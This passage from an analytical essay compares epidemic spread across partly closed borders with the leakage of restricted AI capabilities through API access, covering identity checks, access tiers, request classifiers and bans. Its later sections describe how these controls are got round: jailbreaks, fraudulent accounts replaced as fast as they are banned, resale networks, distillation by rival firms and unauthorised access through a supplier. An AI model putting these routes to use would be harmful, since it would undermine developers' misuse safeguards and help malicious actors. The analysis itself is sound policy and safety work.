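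In a third study, links between networks removed the sharp threshold. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Resilience of networks with community structure*, deleted points at random from two linked networks and measured how much of the system stayed connected. The largest connected piece is a rough guide to how many people a large outbreak could reach, although the study did not model an epidemic. With an average of four links per point, a single network breaks into small fragments once three-quarters of its points are gone. When even a tiny fraction of points also had links to the other network, a large connected piece survived at that level. The researchers compared these connecting points to an outside magnetic field. Iron normally loses its magnetism at a certain temperature, but even a very weak outside field keeps it slightly magnetised beyond that point.

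In random networks at the old threshold, the size of the surviving piece was proportional to the square root of the fraction of connecting points, so making connecting points a hundred times rarer made the piece only about ten times smaller. In networks with very large hubs, the size was closer to proportional to the fraction itself.

This result is weaker evidence about thin borders than it first appears. In the simulations, there were as many links between the two networks as there were points in one of them, and all these links belonged to the few connecting points. If 1 point in 10,000 was a connecting point, each had about 10,000 links to the other network. The simulations therefore show that a few very well-connected travellers can join two populations, but they don't show whether a few links would be enough.

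Dong and colleagues' work supports the import factor. They found that, below the threshold, the effect of adding a few connectors is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold. 
This matches how 1 / (1 − R) grows as R approaches 1, and the cause is the same. Each connector brings in the small cluster around it, and these clusters get larger as the network gets closer to holding together by itself.

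### Which links to break

Achterberg and colleagues simulated the spread of infection across 20 communities to compare breaking links within communities with breaking links between them. When every community was linked to every other, breaking links between communities led to a lower peak and fewer infections in the long run than breaking links within them. When the communities formed a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, concentrating on either kind of link worked better than dividing the effort equally.

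They explain that isolating a badly affected community works in a ring because the disease has few other ways around it, while a fully linked network has too many other sources of infection. They caution that the outcome depends heavily on their assumptions about how people react to infections, and they drew the communities' infection rates at random, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to policy. In another simulation, two communities that reacted differently to infections went through repeated waves, which a single community in the same model cannot do. Svoboda and colleagues' harsh country went through something similar beside its gentle neighbour.

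The length of the links also matters. *Social distancing and epidemic resurgence in agent-based Susceptible-Infectious-Recovered models* (Mukhamadiarov, Deng and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100,000 people who moved around a grid and could also jump to distant places along long-range links. Once 10 per cent of the population was infected, the researchers made people much less likely to use the long-range links but left local movement unchanged. This worked far better than reducing all movement. The researchers advise keeping long-distance connections below 5 per cent of the total while restrictions are lifted.

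Long links are so important on a grid because local spread is slow there. An infected area grows only at its edge, because most infected people inside it are surrounded by others who have already had the disease. A long link lets the disease reach a distant place and start a new area, which then grows at its own edge. In the random networks of the two-country model, local spread is already fast, so a new starting point adds much less.

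### Cuts and the resources needed to end an epidemic

Cuts also determine how hard it is to end an outbreak by treating people. *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2015) considers a health authority that knows who is infected and can cure people at a limited total rate. Cured people can catch the disease again. New infections can occur only along links between an infected and a healthy person, so the number of these links, which is the cut between the two groups, sets the rate of new infections. Treatment makes progress only when it cures people faster than others become infected.

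If everybody starts out infected and the authority cures people one at a time, with no reinfections, the cut rises from zero and returns to zero when everybody is healthy. The network's CutWidth is the lowest peak the authority can achieve by choosing the order of cures. If people stand in a line and each is linked only to their immediate neighbours, the CutWidth is 1, because the authority can cure them in order from one end to the other.

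The researchers studied networks in which nobody has more than a fixed number of links. They found that if the CutWidth grows in proportion to the population and treatment capacity is below a certain multiple of the CutWidth, the expected time to end the epidemic can grow exponentially with the population. Their earlier paper, *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (2014), describes a policy that ends the epidemic quickly when capacity is at least four times the CutWidth and also large enough relative to the number of links per person and the logarithm of the population. The policy concentrates all treatment on one person at a time, chosen to keep the number of links between infected and healthy people low.

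Under this policy, the authority sometimes waits before curing anyone. If every second person in the line is infected, nearly every link joins an infected person to a healthy one, and new infections appear faster than the authority can cure them. The authority does better to let the disease spread until the infected people form solid blocks, and then cure those blocks starting from the edge. Waiting makes sense only in a model that measures the time until the disease dies out and leaves out the harm from infections in the meantime.

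When two countries have only a hundred links between them, infection is easier to control at the border than inside either country. If everyone in B is infected and no one in A is, the cut, meaning the number of links between infected and healthy people, is a hundred. If half the people in one country are infected at random, the cut inside that country is about 2,500. A health authority clearing one country at a time would therefore have the most difficulty inside each country, and could then hold the border with relatively little treatment. A few links are enough to let a disease into an unprotected country, but a country that has cleared the disease is easier to defend because the links are few.

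### Behaviours that need several contacts

A single link can carry a disease because one infected contact is enough to pass it on, but some behaviours spread only when people see several others adopt them. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, called these complex contagions and gave joining a risky protest, believing an unlikely rumour and adopting an unproven technology as examples. Seeing several acquaintances adopt a behaviour may make it seem more credible or legitimate, or the behaviour may become more useful as more people take it up. The adopters have to be different people, because meeting the same one several times does not have this effect.

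They worked out how many links a bridge between two neighbourhoods needs. In their example, people form a ring, and each is linked to the two nearest people on either side. A disease needs only one long link to jump across the ring. A behaviour that people adopt only after two of their contacts have adopted it needs three. The first person on the far side adopts it through two of the links, and a neighbour then adopts it through the third link and their tie to that first person. In general, a behaviour that requires n adopting contacts needs n × (n + 1) / 2 links, so one that requires three contacts needs six. Random links rarely land close enough together to form such a bridge. Replacing local links with random ones can even stop the behaviour from spreading, because it breaks up the clusters of mutual friends that the behaviour depends on.

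In the two-country network, with a hundred boundary links placed at random, about five of A's thousand residents have two or more contacts in B. If everybody in B had adopted a behaviour that requires two contacts, those five would adopt it too, and they might be enough to start it spreading in A. With only ten boundary links, probably nobody in A would have two contacts in B, so the behaviour would stay in B, but about two cases of a disease would still cross into A.

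Later research found that this protection is fragile. Centola and Macy's basic model assumes that a person with too few adopting contacts never adopts. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, allowed a small chance of adopting after contact with one adopter. In simulations with a thousand people, long links sped up the spread once this chance exceeded about 0.7 per cent. They noted that empirical studies usually find a substantial rate of adoption among people with one adopting contact. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* also reports that even a low probability of adopting after one contact favours random networks over clustered ones.

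Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, varied both the chance of adopting a behaviour after few contacts and the chance after many. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks spread the behaviour at least 5 per cent further than random ones in only 22 per cent of the combinations. Their advantage shrank when people stayed influential for longer or had more neighbours. Clustering helped mainly when adoption was almost impossible below the required number of contacts and almost certain above it.

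If a single contact is sometimes enough for someone to adopt a behaviour, having few links between the groups again mostly delays its spread. With a hundred links between the groups and a 1 per cent chance of adoption along each, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody in group A adopts the behaviour in the first round. The need for more than one contact may still matter for how AI tools spread among ordinary users, who often wait to see colleagues using a new product. It offers little protection against somebody who already wants a restricted capability, because that person needs only one supplier.

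## What partly closed borders did in real epidemics

Governments that restrict travel in an epidemic usually close their borders only partly. They may ban foreign visitors but let citizens return, or stop flights but leave the roads open. While cases are still rising abroad, a partial closure mostly postpones the disease's arrival, and a short formula gives the length of the delay.

### How much time a partial closure buys

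Suppose cases abroad grow exponentially at rate r, so the number of infected travellers who reach the border on day t is proportional to eʳᵗ. If the closure stops a fraction p of them, the number who get through is proportional to (1 − p)eʳᵗ. The delay D is the time that growth abroad needs to make up for the closure, so (1 − p)eʳᴰ = 1 and

D = ln(1 / (1 − p)) / r

If cases double every three days, the growth rate r is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 a day. Stopping 90 per cent of arrivals then delays the epidemic by 10 days, and stopping 99 per cent delays it by 20.

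| Share of arrivals stopped | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 20 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 60 days |

The formula assumes that the closure starts before any infected traveller has arrived and that cases abroad keep growing at the same rate. If the outbreak abroad peaks first, the delay is longer and the disease may never arrive.

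Travel limits delay an epidemic's arrival much less when the outbreak abroad is growing. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a review of travel measures, lists a simulation with average delays of 5.3 days when travel falls by 80 per cent, 11.7 days at 90 per cent and 131.7 days at 99 per cent. These figures closely match the extra wait for the next infected traveller if infected people tried to leave at a constant rate of one every 1.3 days. Stopping 99 per cent of travellers would then make the wait a hundred times as long. In a growing outbreak, more infected people try to leave each day, so most of that wait disappears.

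### Swine flu and the Wuhan travel ban

After the alert over H1N1 influenza (swine flu) in April 2009, air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) estimated the effect with a simulation of 3,362 areas around the world, linked by airline and commuting data and fitted to the dates on which the virus reached each country. The fall in traffic delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90 per cent cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, and by less than 20 days even if the cut had started weeks earlier.

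Their disease settings imply that cases doubled about every four days. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 3 days for the 40 per cent cut and 13 days for the 90 per cent cut. The match for 90 per cent is rougher than it looks, because they measured that delay relative to the epidemic with the real fall in traffic, not with normal travel.

Bajardi and colleagues also asked whether travel cuts could have contained the virus at its source. They used a reproduction number for places instead of people, the average number of new places that one infected place infects. A few airports have so many connections that this number stayed well above 1 unless the disease was barely contagious or travel almost stopped.

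China closed Wuhan's airport and restricted travel out of the city on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (*The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, 2020) used a later version of the same simulation, in which COVID-19 cases doubled every 4.2 days. In the simulation, Wuhan had about 118,000 infections on the eve of the ban, and the rest of mainland China had about 7,500. Because so many cases were already outside the city, the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in the mainland by only about three days. Tian and colleagues (*An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, 2020) likewise concluded that the ban came too late to stop the virus, which reached 262 cities within 28 days.

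The ban helped other countries more at first. About 86 per cent of the cases that China exported had come from Wuhan, and Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the ban cut exported cases by 77 per cent in early February. By the formula, a cut of that size delays an epidemic by about nine days. In the simulation, exported cases were growing again within two to three weeks, now from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities with outbreaks.

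They also compared restrictions on travel from China with measures that reduced transmission inside China. With a 40 per cent cut in travel and no change in transmission, other countries would detect 170 imported cases a day by 1 March. Raising the travel cut to 90 per cent would lower the number to 35. Keeping it at 40 per cent but reducing transmission in China by a quarter would lower the number to 26, because the slower growth would have compounded for weeks.

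*Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* reports an even smaller delay. The fall in travel within China prevented an estimated 70 per cent of exported cases between 28 January and 7 February, but delayed a major epidemic in Japan by a median of only two days. The formula would give a delay of about a week. Infected travellers who had arrived before 28 January may explain the difference.

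These studies don't independently test the formula. Each compares what happened with a model in which people travelled more. When cases in the model grow exponentially, a logarithmic delay follows almost automatically.

### Longer delays in the data

Comparisons of real outbreaks across countries suggest longer delays than simulated epidemics do. Yang, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19*, examined 165 countries from January to July 2020. Countries that introduced any travel control before their first reported case reached their first peak an average of 36 days later than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 61 days).

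Travel controls alone probably did not cause all of this delay. If cases abroad doubled every 4.2 days, a closure would have to stop about 99.7 per cent of infected travellers to produce a 36-day delay, and many of the early controls only screened people on arrival. Countries that acted early at the border may also have differed in other ways that slowed their outbreaks. Yang and colleagues adjusted for population density and domestic measures and still found that the first peak took 1.22 times as long to arrive in these countries. But the strictest controls had no clear association with a later peak in deaths, perhaps because only 20 countries had introduced them before their first case.

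The economist Michael Clemens has studied earlier influenza pandemics, which began in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. The disease arrived one to two weeks later in countries that had 50 per cent less international mobility before the pandemic, but there was no detectable reduction in final mortality. By the formula, a 50 per cent cut should delay arrival by one doubling time, which is somewhat shorter than the observed delay for a fast-growing influenza. We would expect no effect on deaths if the disease arrives later but the population is no better protected by then.

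The overall effect of border measures during COVID-19 is still disputed. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a synthesis of systematic reviews, describes their role in reducing transmission as unclear. The measures ranged from travel advice to hotel quarantine and complete closure, so their average effect would not mean much.

### Borders that stopped almost everyone

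Some places kept a pandemic out. According to *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, border closure protected several Pacific islands from the 1918–19 influenza. *Countries with delayed COVID-19 introduction* examines 24 countries that COVID-19 reached late or not at all. More than half had closed their air, land and sea borders by the end of March 2020, and ten had still reported no cases by 18 February 2021. The study could not isolate the effect of the closures, and many of the countries were remote islands.

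A small island may have so few infected visitors to begin with that a nearly complete closure stops them all. The delay formula leaves out this advantage. As in the two-country model, the chance of staying free of the disease depends on the number of infected people who get in, not the share who are stopped.

New Zealand had far more travellers than a small Pacific island and relied on strict quarantine to keep infections near zero. Quarantine lets people enter but keeps them apart from residents until they are unlikely to be infectious. In the formula, p is then the share of infected arrivals who never mix with residents while infectious. A country can push p close to 1 this way without turning away its own citizens, though it needs enough places to house arrivals.

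### When a neighbour does not restrict

The two-country simulation fixes the number of cross-border contacts, but real restrictions on one side can change how many people cross. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, studied this in the United States, where states and counties introduced stay-at-home orders on different dates. They used location data from more than 27 million mobile devices in 2,502 counties between 1 March and 18 April 2020. They estimated the effect of an order by comparing changes in movement in counties with an order to changes over the same days in counties without one.

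When only one county in a pair had an order, travel from it to the open county rose by 0.55 per cent, while travel in the other direction fell by 1.2 per cent. When both had orders, travel between them fell by 0.51 per cent. These effects are small, but *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), a follow-up that also covered reopenings, estimated that travel from locked-down places to open ones rose by 12 to 29 per cent. Some people presumably went where businesses were still open and could bring the infection home. A one-sided restriction can therefore cause some of the cross-border contact that undermines it.

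Restrictions in other states also reduced movement. Holtz and colleagues found that when 36 per cent of the states with geographic or social ties to a given state issued orders, movement in that state fell as much as if it had issued its own. Part of the effect came through social ties, measured by Facebook friendships, so people were apparently influenced by what their friends in other states were doing.

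The researchers then built a model in which each state weighs the burden of its restrictions against missing a target for movement. States that failed to coordinate could have 69 per cent less utility than states that did. This figure depends on the burdens and targets the researchers assumed. The study measured only movement, so the figure is not an estimate of extra infections or deaths.

Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland had an open land border during the first year of the pandemic, and Northern Ireland controlled COVID-19 less well. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* attributes between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the Republic's five border counties to the weaker control in the north. That was 26 to 35 per cent of all cases in those counties, but only 3 to 4 per cent of cases in the Republic as a whole.

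A leaky border can evidently raise case numbers substantially nearby while having little effect on the national total. The national figure is not a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many cases the Republic would have had without restrictions. The estimate also depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between border counties and the rest of the country.

The best-known estimate of the harm to Europe when one country reopens alone is a forecast. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues, 2020) used phone data to simulate movement between small regions. In each run, one country lifted its measures on 15 April 2020 while the others kept theirs for at least four more weeks. Reopening France early had the largest effect. A quarter of Europe's population then caught the disease 35 days sooner than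 if all countries had reopened together. Reopening a small or poorly connected country early changed little.

Timing mattered even when every country spent the same number of weeks under lockdown. With four three-week lockdowns, community transmission ended across Europe in 90 per cent of simulations if all countries locked down together, and in 5 per cent if half locked down at a time. When lockdowns were staggered, some countries were always open, so the disease could grow there and spread back to the rest.

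The simulations included no arrivals from outside Europe, so the 90 per cent figure is not a realistic estimate of the chance of elimination. Ruktanonchai and colleagues also thought their model would overestimate spread, since it did not make travellers return home after a short trip. With two short lockdowns, however, the staggered schedule ended with fewer cases because more people had become immune.

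### When imported cases matter

Imported cases matter much less where the disease is already spreading widely. Russell, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, estimated how many infected travellers each country would receive without travel restrictions and compared that number with its local infections. At 2020's reduced travel volumes, imports would have made up more than 10 per cent of new cases in 74 of 136 countries in May. By September they would have made up 10 per cent or less in 125 of 162 countries, and less than 1 per cent in 44. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range of 8 to 97 countries for the last figure.

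Imports can matter even when they are a small share of cases. If m infected travellers arrive each day and R is below 1, daily cases settle at m / (1 − R), and imports make up 1 − R of the total. With an R of 0.95, imports are only 5 per cent of cases, but the other 95 per cent descend from earlier imports, and the outbreak would die out if the arrivals stopped. With an R of 1.5, the outbreak grows even if nobody else arrives. Russell and colleagues therefore looked at local growth as well, and judged travel restrictions least likely to help in the 22 of those 44 countries that were far from the threshold between growth and decline.

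The same formula explains why strict quarantine was so important to New Zealand. Suppose ten infected arrivals a day enter the community. A country willing to accept 1,000 new cases a day can hold that level with an R of 0.99. A country that wants no more than 20 needs an R of 0.5, which requires much stricter rules for everyone. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* similarly reports that border cases had little effect on how long the country spent under strict measures if it tolerated moderate levels of infection, but a significant effect if it tried to keep infections very low.

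Boundary links are therefore most likely to decide the outcome when a country has few infections of its own and the disease is common among the people who enter. Even then, the lasting damage depends on whether the country lifts its restrictions before its residents have some other protection. Bajardi and colleagues noted that a two-week delay would help health services prepare for H1N1 but would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. New Zealand kept its border nearly closed for much longer, and had vaccinated most of its adults against COVID-19 by the time it gave up elimination in late 2021. The virus then spread widely, but the population was much better protected than in 2020.

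## What rationing access at the API changes

At a border, officials get one chance to stop an infected traveller, and nobody controls whom the traveller meets afterwards. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers handles every request, so it can refuse each new one. It can also check users' identities, set access tiers, cap usage, screen and log requests, and eventually withdraw access, while border officials in an epidemic have at best weak versions of these controls.

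### From login to ban

A developer can check who a customer is before selling them its riskiest capabilities. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, uses identity checks like those banks make on new customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. From 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models also need a login that resists phishing, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). This makes it harder for an outsider to take over a vetted person's account. But a person's identity is only a rough guide to what they intend. Passport checks at a border have a similar weakness, since a passport doesn't show whether the traveller is infected.

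The customer's access tier determines what the model will help with. OpenAI had three tiers in May 2026. In its example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 won't write a working attack on a published software flaw. It will write one for vetted defenders to use on systems they are authorised to test. Only a smaller group with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber can have the model try the attack on a live target. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

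Anthropic made a sharper split in June 2026, when it sold one underlying model under two names at the same price. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse for hacking, biology and chemistry. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version that kept the hacking safeguards but lacked the biology and chemistry ones. An API provider can therefore grant some capabilities and withhold others, but a country that lets in a traveller also lets in any infection they carry, unless it quarantines them first.

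Developers can also cap how much each account uses. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for the first two weeks and planned to charge for usage after that, because it expected heavy demand and had limited computing capacity. Its reasons were commercial, but the same mechanism limits how much a misused account can do. In the epidemic model, a cap of two meetings a day works only if people keep to it, whereas a developer's servers count every request and can refuse any over the limit.

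Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to collect training data for a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Some of those sessions were harmless, because Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Airport health checks are much cruder than this screening, because an infected traveller may have no symptoms, while a request for help with an attack usually has to describe part of the attack.

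Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to catch requests that look harmless individually but add up to a harmful one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access make every use of a frontier model traceable to an accountable party. Contact tracers in an epidemic, by contrast, rely largely on people's memories and often can't tell which meeting passed on the disease.

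Finally, the developer can end access for one customer or for everyone, as Anthropic did for both models in June 2026, whereas a health authority cannot undo an infection. But ending access stops only future answers, and customers keep any code or advice the model has already given them.

### Adding up the leaked use

Twenty infected travellers who enter an unprotected country can start an epidemic. If twenty accounts for a restricted model fall into the wrong hands, they remain twenty accounts, and the developer can cap and close each of them. The harmful help that gets out is a sum over the accounts:

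Leaked use = Σ (v × m × d)

Here v is the number of requests an account makes per day, m is the chance that a request yields harmful help despite the screening, and d is the number of days before the developer detects and closes the account.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the twenty accounts makes 500 requests a day, 1 request in 1,000 obtains harmful help, and the developer closes all the accounts after 30 days. The leak is then 20 × 500 × 0.001 × 30 = 300 harmful answers. The table compares this with twenty infections in a large population with an R of 3, assuming each case causes its three new cases within ten days.

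| Period | New infections from 20 imported cases | Harmful answers from 20 leaked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 60 | 100 |
| Days 11–20 | 180 | 100 |
| Days 21–30 | 540 | 100 |
| Days 31–40 | 1,620 | 0 |

An infection and a harmful answer are not comparable harms, so the comparison covers only how their totals grow. Forty accounts would leak twice as many harmful answers as twenty, and halving the time to detection would halve the total. There is no threshold like the one at an R of 1 in an epidemic.

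Some accounts do far more harm than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic traced an operation against roughly fifty organisations to two people, apparently undergraduates in China. In another case, a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform. If one of the twenty accounts in the example obtained harmful help with 1 request in 10, it would receive 1,500 harmful answers, compared with 285 for the other nineteen together. Closing that account after 3 days instead of 30 would prevent 1,350 of the total 1,785 harmful answers.

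These leaks are separate from the leakage rate. People would obtain accounts by fraud even if every developer had the same rules, so this harm is part of H(all) as well as H(only A). Open competitors might reduce this harm, because someone who can buy access to a comparable model elsewhere has little reason to use fraud to get into a restricted one.

### What safeguards do to the chance of misuse

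The chance of misuse, m, is the hardest term to estimate. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, approach it by measuring how much time safeguards add to an attack. A team of testers tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A second team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time each ban should add. The developer then estimates how many people would still be willing to try.

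Suppose an attack takes a novice 20 weeks without the model and 8 weeks with it. With no safeguards, the model adds potential attackers who are willing to spend at least 8 weeks but less than 20. If safeguards and bans delay the attack by 9 weeks, it takes 17, and the model adds only the people willing to spend between 17 and 20. If they delay it by more than 12 weeks, the model adds nobody. These figures are invented, and Clymer and colleagues also describe a hypothetical developer, so their method has yet to show how much real safeguards delay an attack.

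A published universal jailbreak would spread more like a disease. It would raise m for every account at once, and the number of people using it could grow quickly as they told others. But the developer could block the technique for everybody with one update to the screening, which no health authority can do with a disease. The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe include daily updates and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

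A jailbreak may also unlock very little. A disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 was one reason for the government's June order. When Anthropic restored the model, it reported that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, and that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison was the right one to make, because an answer that people could easily have got from another model adds little harm, even if it breaks the developer's rules.

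### How the risk depends on the type of access

The sum assumes that an account holder can only send requests and read the answers. In the RUSI research paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) compared this kind of access with deeper kinds. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind contributes to risks such as theft and jailbreaks. They call the ratings indicative, and the ratings apply to outside evaluators who test closed models, not to ordinary customers.

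Sending requests was among the least risky forms of access overall, although it was rated high for jailbreaks. Permission to change a model's internal workings was the riskiest, because it lets an intruder remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour that affects later users. Access to the weights can also make the linear sum irrelevant, since one recipient can copy them without limit. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

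Every kind of access became riskier when credentials were stolen or when access continued after the authorised work had ended. Stolen credentials add accounts to the sum, and lingering access increases d. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, which caps d even if nobody notices the misuse.

Developers can also offer less than ordinary API access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background and give the customer only a specific output, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, so the customer can't ask the model to write an attack. This should greatly reduce m, though perhaps not to zero, because a list of flaws in widely used open-source code could help attackers as well as its maintainers.

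### Fraudulent accounts and resale

In practice, the number of accounts may not stay at twenty. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material, an average of about 670 per account. One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

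Bans achieve less when banned accounts can be replaced. If someone instantly replaces each of the twenty accounts in the earlier example, the accounts keep producing 10 harmful answers a day however quickly the developer closes them. The total after a year is 3,650, compared with 300 without replacement. Faster detection helps only if opening a new account takes time or money. Someone who can open only two accounts a day has about 60 running at once if each lasts 30 days, but 6 if each lasts 3 days.

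Even with replacement, the total grows linearly if the number of accounts stays constant. A reseller can make it grow faster by spending the profits on more accounts. Such reinvestment is this channel's closest equivalent to an R above 1, although growth still depends on finding customers and on how many accounts the developer lets through.

Demand for resold access appears to be large. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a public grey market in access to AI models, much larger than the handful of AI companies that Anthropic accused. The resellers' customers share whatever access the underlying accounts can get from the developer, so resale divides the supply rather than copying it. But the identity check applies only to the account holder, so the developer may not know who is sending the requests.

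Resale also weakens price as a limit on use. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of Fable 5's output. If each answer in the earlier example were 2,000 tokens long, the 300,000 requests would cost $30,000 for output alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports resale prices for Claude as low as a tenth of the official rate. At that price, the same output would cost $3,000.

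Some sellers offering these bargains may quietly supply a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three resale services with the official ones and found evidence of substitution in some of the products tested. Counting everyone who buys resold access would therefore overstate how many people reach the restricted model.

Counts of banned accounts are an even rougher guide. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Earlier editions of the same page, Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025), give 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 690,000 for the first. Some of the increase may come from more customers or better detection. The description of the bans has also expanded from breaches of the usage policy alone to include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. The counts can't supply values for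 m or d because they don't show how long the accounts had been open or what their holders did with them.

Bans on this scale produce mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The number of mistakes could be higher, since some people who were wrongly banned probably never appealed.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

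Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had been able to use the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

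The case fits the linear sum in one respect, because the reports describe a group of users that stayed small. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so m was apparently close to zero. But that was the users' choice, not a result of Anthropic's controls.

The time to detection is less reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access, so its access had lasted up to three weeks. The model was one of the most tightly restricted in the world, with few legitimate users whose activity could hide an intruder's. If five people had each sent 500 requests a day for 20 days, they would have sent 50,000 in total. If 1 in 100 of those requests had obtained help with an attack, 500 harmful answers would have leaked, more than in the earlier example with twenty accounts.

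### Whether vetted partners resemble exempt workers

Vetted partners, like the essential workers whom the epidemic model exempts from its cap on meetings, get an exemption because other people depend on their work. Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners and added about 150 more organisations in June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

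The comparison fails when the exempt group grows. In the epidemic model, the outbreak starts to grow once about a sixth of the population is exempt from a cap of two. Going from 200 vetted organisations to 400 would roughly double the expected leaks if the new partners were as careful as the old ones, but it would not cross a similar threshold.

Vetted partners can also reduce the risk to everyone else. If one of them uses Mythos 5 to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, people without access to it are safer too. In the epidemic model, an essential worker's extra meetings only add infections, because the model leaves out the value of the work. A better parallel would be a nurse who vaccinates people door to door. The nurse might infect some of them but protects many more.

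The resemblance is closer for the people around the exempt group. Each partner is an organisation with its own employees and suppliers, and a developer can vet the organisation carefully and still know little about the people who work with it. If 200 partners each gave 50 people access, and 1 in 1,000 of those 10,000 people lost control of their credentials each year, that alone would leak ten accounts a year. The people who got into Mythos Preview reportedly did so partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

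Gutin and colleagues picked their essential workers at random. AI developers instead choose partners they consider trustworthy and useful, which should lower m. RUSI objects in its commentary on gatekeeping that each company sets its tiers ad hoc, and asks what published criteria apply and what recourse a rejected applicant has. A hospital or small utility might need the model's help as much as a large technology company does, but find it harder to get onto the list.

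*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that developers keep or prioritise access for national cyber security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when they cut off other customers. This resembles an official list of essential workers. Anthropic made no such exemption when it suspended its models in June, so the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else.

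## When AI capability is copied rather than used

Using a restricted model through an API doesn't give anyone else access to it. A user can pass on an answer, but anyone with a different question still has to send it to the developer. Access therefore doesn't spread from user to user as an infection does, and leakage through accounts grows only as more accounts are leaked. But a rival can train its own model on the answers, a thief can take the weights, or a developer can publish them. Each of these creates a new supplier that the original developer doesn't control.

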